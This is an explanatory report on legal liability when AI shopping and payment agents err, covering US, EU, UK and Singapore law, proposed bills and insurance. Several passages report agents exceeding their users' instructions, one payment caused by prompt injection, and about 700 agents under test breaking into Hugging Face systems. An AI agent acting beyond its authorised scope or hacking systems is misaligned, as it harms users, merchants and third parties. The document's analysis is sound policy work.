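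The same problem could affect ordinary shopping. If a million households' agents pick up reports of a nappy shortage and each buys an extra $50 worth, they spend $50 million in a few minutes and cause the shortage themselves, even though each stays within its cap. Only somebody who can see many agents' orders at once could slow this down, such as a provider that spreads out similar orders or a shop that limits how many it accepts. A provider could also pause all its agents, but that would stop unrelated payments such as rent.

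## Deciding who answers for a loss

Pausing an agent stops further purchases but doesn't cover losses from the ones it has already made. A court can't order the agent to pay for those losses, because an AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. Any dispute is therefore about which person or company should pay.

A British Columbia tribunal applied this rule to Air Canada in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. The case was fairly easy because the airline's chatbot had given false information about the airline's fares. If a customer's agent makes the mistake instead, the airline may have done nothing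 wrong.

### How US law attributes a purchase

Agency law covers people who act for others. Suppose a human travel agent books the wrong weekend. The traveller may still owe the airline the fare if the traveller's conduct gave the airline good reason to believe the agent was allowed to make the booking. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The traveller can then claim the money back from the travel agent, who had a duty to follow instructions.

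The second half of this arrangement doesn't work with an AI agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so an AI agent isn't an "agent" in the legal sense. The traveller may still owe the fare but can only claim against the provider, whose terms of service may limit what it owes.

Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. It allows two of these programs, such as a family's agent and an airline's booking system, to form a binding contract even if nobody knew about it. According to the official comments, programs might one day act autonomously, and it would be up to the courts to adapt the definition.

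UETA also lets people undo some mistakes, but its wording doesn't fit this situation well. An individual can undo their own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave them no chance to correct it, they report it promptly, and they haven't benefited from the purchase. When the family's agent picks the wrong date, no individual has made an error, and most airline sites show the date before payment anyway. The ordinary law of mistake is unlikely to help either, since the airline had no reason to know the family wanted another weekend.

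### Stolen credentials, overreach and bad choices

Whether the family owes the airline is a separate question from whether its bank must refund the payment. Regulation E covers consumers' debit cards and bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both protect people against unauthorised payments, but they define "unauthorised" differently. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

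| What happened | Debit card or bank account | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen credential | Covered. The customer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and more if they wait | Covered. The customer loses at most $50 |
| The agent buys something after the user told it not to | Unsettled, but the existing rule on exceeded authority favours the bank | Unsettled. It may depend on apparent authority |
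| The agent makes a bad choice within its instructions | Not covered | Not covered, unless the merchant failed to deliver what it promised |

Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable even for payments that exceed that permission, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make payments. The rule's drafters were thinking of relatives and colleagues. Software isn't a "person" under the rule, although the company that runs it is. It is still unclear how a court would treat a token issued to an AI agent.

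The closest credit card precedent is *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), in which a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for some flights but not for charters. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had given him apparent authority, so the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use didn't apply. An airline that receives a valid token from a family's agent could make a similar argument, since it can't see the instruction the agent ignored.

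A payment caused by prompt injection falls between theft and overreach. The bank could treat it as made by an agent the customer had authorised, while the customer could call it fraud by a stranger. The customer's view seems fairer, particularly because they receive no benefit from the payment, but a bank is unlikely to accept it without a ruling.

Firms have less protection for bank transfers, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Under the commercial rules that most states have adopted, a transfer generally counts as the firm's own if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to. An agent with valid credentials would pass such a procedure, so a company like Acme would probably have to seek compensation from its provider.

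### One flight on the wrong weekend

Suppose a parent asks for a flight on Friday 9 July 2027, and the agent books a nonrefundable one for $600 on Friday 16 July. If the parent notices within a day, they may be able to avoid the loss. US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation for that long, if the customer books directly with the airline at least a week before departure. If the parent notices three days later, those rules no longer help.

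| Who might pay | Reason to charge them | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | Chose to delegate, and may have approved a screen showing the date | Asked for the right date and may never have seen the booking |
| The agent's provider | Had both the request and the booking, and could have compared them | The request may have been ambiguous |
| The airline | Can often resell the seat | Sold exactly what the agent ordered and never saw the request |
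| The travel site that ranked the flights | May have put the wrong weekend first, perhaps for a fee | Isn't at fault if its results were right and the agent misread them |
| The card company | Could block a purchase that doesn't match a recorded request | Normally sees only the amount and the merchant |

On these facts, the provider has the weakest excuse, because it had a clear date and could have checked the ticket against it with ordinary software. According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York told the conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

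Small changes to the facts weaken the case against the provider. If the travel site ignored the date filter and labelled the flight wrongly, the site should pay. If the parent approved a screen that clearly showed 16 July, they should probably bear at least part of the loss, although the experiments on approval fatigue are a reason not to treat every tap as careful consent. If the parent wrote only "some weekend in July", the agent didn't exceed its instructions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive one than the user expected.

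The provider would also hold most of the evidence. In a Regulation E dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised a payment. A similar rule for agents would require the provider to produce the original request or refund the fare, which would give it a reason to keep good records.

### Charging whoever can prevent the mistake most cheaply

The argument for charging the provider applies a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the law places a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, that party has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

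In a hypothetical example, a provider's agents book a million flights a year at $600 each, and 0.5% are for the wrong date. That is 5,000 wrong bookings and $3 million of losses.

- The provider can add a date check for $200,000 a year, which prevents 80% of the errors. It saves $2.4 million, or $2.2 million after costs.
- Users can check each booking themselves. At 50 cents of their time per booking, this costs $500,000. If they catch 60% of the errors, it saves $1.8 million, or $1.3 million after costs.

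The provider's date check is the better one. With it in place, $600,000 of losses remain. The users' checks would prevent $360,000 of those losses but cost $500,000, so it would be cheaper for users to stop checking. But if users are legally liable for every mistake, they have to keep checking, and the provider has less reason to add the date check.

This result depends on the type of error. Only the parent knows that the family hates early flights, so the easiest way to prevent that kind of mistake is for the parent to say so in the request. The airline can do little to prevent the wrong booking, but it may be able to reduce the loss by reselling the seat. Requiring it to refund every nonrefundable fare would go too far, because some travellers choose those fares for their lower price.

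The card industry adopted a rule like this in October 2015, when the main US card networks changed who bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, it was usually the issuing bank. Under the new rule, the loss fell on the merchant's side if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop couldn't read the chip. Otherwise, it stayed with the bank. The networks made this change through their own contracts, without new legislation, and it gave both sides a reason to buy the safer technology.

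A similar rule for agents might make a merchant that ignores a signed mandate pay for any loss the mandate would have prevented. If the agent sent no mandate, the provider would pay. The provider would also pay if everyone checked the mandate but the agent had drafted it with the wrong date, unless the family had a fair chance to notice the mistake before signing.

There are several good objections to this approach:

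- It is easy to check whether a shop has a chip reader but much harder to decide whether an agent misunderstood a vague request. Investigating a $600 dispute could cost more than the ticket.
- Losses can move. Chips made counterfeit cards less useful in shops, but criminals could still use stolen card numbers online. A liability rule for signed mandates might similarly push dishonest sellers towards payment methods that don't use them.
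- Small businesses may struggle to pay for the technology. A small hotel that can't read mandates might decide to refuse agents altogether.
- Refunds can make users careless or dishonest. Somebody who changes their mind about a holiday could blame the agent.
- Some agents have no separate provider, because the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

A deductible would discourage carelessness. If the parent bore the first $50 of the lost fare, they would still have a reason to check the booking. The provider would pass its share of the losses on to customers, but in the example the entire $3 million lost before any precautions comes to only $3 per booking. Careful users would subsidise careless ones, as they already do with card fraud.

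### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed duties for shopping agents in the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. He published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The record of the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and it has not become law.

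The bill centres on a "custodial user agent". *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June text published by Senator Mark Warner's office, defines this as software that a user authorises to act on a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The introduced bill keeps the main structure, judging by Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis.

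| Subject | June draft | July bill, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A user can appoint an agent to shop and manage accounts "on the same terms as a user" | The same right of delegation |
| Revocation | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must provide for an easy way to withdraw authority and promptly tell the platform | Standards work covers revocation, and platforms can cut off an agent's access in appropriate cases |
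| Records | Agents keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, except any the user told them to delete | Agents keep real-time auditable records |
| Technical standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has 180 days to identify open protocols or publish model standards | NIST does the same job, potentially drawing on the work of existing internet standards groups |

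NIST's task would address several gaps in current systems. The June draft calls for credentials with limited scope, ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, real-time revocation of authority, and auditable records. With real-time revocation, a travel site could refuse a booking even if the agent still held an old token. The exception for deleted records is a weakness because a user who tells the agent to clear its history might destroy evidence needed for a later refund.

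Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. In return, large platforms could no longer simply exclude registered agents, as Amazon does now. They could still set security standards and reasonable fees. Under the June draft, a provider could appeal to the FTC if a platform refused its agent.

The agent would have to act with ordinary care, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. No contract could waive these duties. That would give legal force to much of the duty of loyalty Wagman wants, without banning every commission. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, explains the June draft and says providers might earn money from affiliate links if they don't put the user's interests second.

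Booking 16 July instead of 9 July would plainly go against the user's directions, but the bill might not get the parent a refund. Under the June draft, the parent could complain to the FTC but would have no new right to sue. The provider must take reasonable measures to prevent violations by its agents, but an agent's own violations count as the provider's only when they form "a pattern or practice". The FTC can seek refunds when companies break its rules, though it is unlikely to open a case over one $600 ticket.

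Davis Wright Tremaine notes that S. 5051 leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user, and how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide losses. The June draft sets up a group of government agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", but the group's stated task doesn't mention the user whose agent made the mistake. The bill is therefore more useful for controlling agents and producing evidence than for deciding who bears a loss.

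### Liability bills after the September hearing

A Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 dealt more directly with liability, though mainly for hacking. It followed a series of attacks by AI agents, including one in July in which about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, compared agents to other products and said the people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the harm.

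Hawley's bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. Roll Call described the bill as upcoming on the morning of 1 October, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported later that day that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it.

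Recklessness is a hard standard to meet when an agent books the wrong flight. A provider might be reckless if it released an agent knowing that it often misread dates, but probably not if it tested the agent reasonably well and the agent still made a few errors.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Ohm also thought existing law could do a lot, through the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and through state tort law. He was more doubtful about criminal law, which often requires proof of intent that software may not have.

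In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts announced a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It seems to apply more clearly to the strangers who received false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs trial than to a parent whose own agent booked the wrong flight, because the parent is the provider's customer, not a third party.

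None of these proposals is law, and they face strong opposition. Several Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. The day before, the White House had announced safety commitments from AI executives. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but customers couldn't use them to get a refund in court.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

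EU law generally gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason, so they can return shoes an agent chose badly. This right doesn't cover airline tickets or hotel bookings for specific dates.

EU payment law also has a rule that could apply to agents with open-ended budgets. If a customer authorises a payment through a merchant without fixing the exact amount, and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask their bank for a refund. The rule predates spending agents and covers only the amount charged, so a correctly priced flight booked for the wrong weekend wouldn't qualify.

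The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses like the $600 fare. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

British customers have many of the same rights. If they pay by credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes the card company share responsibility when a merchant breaks its contract or misleads them about a purchase costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This would help if an airline's own agent misstated a baggage allowance, but not if the customer's agent ordered the wrong flight and the airline supplied it.

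Britain also has a precedent for dividing a loss. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. It makes sense for the receiving bank to bear part of the loss because it can watch for accounts that collect stolen money. It is less certain that the scheme would cover a loss when a criminal tricks the customer's agent instead of the customer.

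A leading court decision on software that trades by itself is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led its platform to close two customers' positions automatically, placing orders on their behalf to buy from the trading program of another customer, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, claiming they were a mistake, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it. Because B2C2's program only followed its code, the judges asked what its programmer had known when writing it, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That test is harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody writes its response to each situation in advance.

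Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, focuses on preventing such disputes. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A firm that followed it would limit what its agent can access and identify the decisions that need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary and doesn't create a right to a refund, but it makes clear that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

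### What financial supervisors expect

Financial firms have less room to blame their software. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, applies its ordinary supervision rules whatever technology a broker uses. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without a person's approval, exceed the authority a user intended, or make decisions through many steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, record its actions, restrict its behaviour and decide where a person must be involved.

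The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reaches a similar result through CPS 230, a general standard on operational risk in force since July 2025. The standard makes a firm's board ultimately accountable for managing those risks, including risks from important outside suppliers. An Australian bank that buys a payment agent from an AI company therefore still answers to APRA if the agent fails.

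These duties don't automatically compensate a customer. Even if a supervisor fines a bank for weak controls, the customer still has to prove a claim. The duties do affect contracts, because a bank that must answer for its supplier has good reason to demand logs, prompt warnings of faults and a promise to pay for certain losses. Davis Wright Tremaine advises firms to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agents' suppliers. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a household normally has to accept or reject the terms the provider offers.

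### Insurance and voluntary guarantees

Insurance can make a provider's promise to pay more credible, but general liability insurance, the usual business policy, may not help. It mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't normally pay if an agent booked the wrong flight. Insurers have also started to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. However, Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that covers some losses when an AI system performs badly.

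An insurer can price mistakes that happen independently. In the earlier example, 5,000 wrong flights a year would cost about $3 million, and the total would vary little from year to year. But if an update made the agent get every date wrong for one day, at about 2,740 bookings a day, the loss would be $1.6 million, more than half the usual annual total. If several providers rely on the same model, one insurer could receive claims from all of them at once. The insurer would probably want to cap what it pays for each event and have a say in how providers test their updates.

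Card companies can act without waiting for legislation or insurers. Their usual zero-liability promises cover only fraud, but American Express plans to protect customers against agent errors. That protection could reasonably include the wrong flight, because the parent asked for a specific date. The customer would still need an eligible card and an agent that sends American Express the request.

A provider's promise to refund bookings made for the wrong dates is also more persuasive than a claim that its agent is reliable, because each mistake costs the provider money. But a guarantee that pays up to $100 won't cover the flight, and one the provider can cancel at any time offers little security for a trip eight months away.

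### Whether strict liability would discourage useful agents

The argument against strict liability, which has some force, is that providers would respond by letting agents do less. For the household with 40 orders a month and a 1% error rate, refunding every mistake in full would cost the provider an average of $20 a month, as much as the price of ChatGPT Plus. Booking one $5,000 trip would add an expected $50. A provider might therefore refuse to book trips, or ask the user to approve each one.

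However, without the rule, the household would bear most of that $20. Strict liability moves this cost to the provider, which can improve the model. If returns recover 80% of the price, the provider pays $4 a month, and if it also cuts the error rate to 0.1%, it pays 40 cents. It could charge more for an agent that handles nonrefundable purchases, and some families would pay the extra. The rule does add the costs of investigating claims, paying false ones and covering users who have become careless.

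On the other hand, clear liability could make people more willing to delegate. Someone who knows that a booking for the wrong date will cost them at most $50 has less reason to approve every booking. Credit cards offer an encouraging comparison, since Americans used them far more after Congress limited cardholders' fraud losses in 1970. But cards also spread for many other reasons, and nobody has tested how much a refund guarantee changes what people let an agent buy. Wallet and Muse show that providers may insist on approvals even without strict liability.

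The case for strict liability is strongest when the agent harms strangers. Someone who receives a false invoice never agreed to use the agent and couldn't have negotiated its terms. A customer can at least choose between providers, although that choice offers little protection if all of them disclaim responsibility.

For customers, a narrower rule seems better than making the provider pay for every disappointment. The provider would refund losses, minus a small deductible, when its agent departs from the customer's instructions on something a computer can check, such as the date, price, payee or number of bags. It would owe nothing just because a hotel wasn't relaxing, unless it had been careless or had steered the customer for a commission. A provider could sell a riskier agent with a lower spending cap, so that customers who accepted more of the risk would have less to lose.
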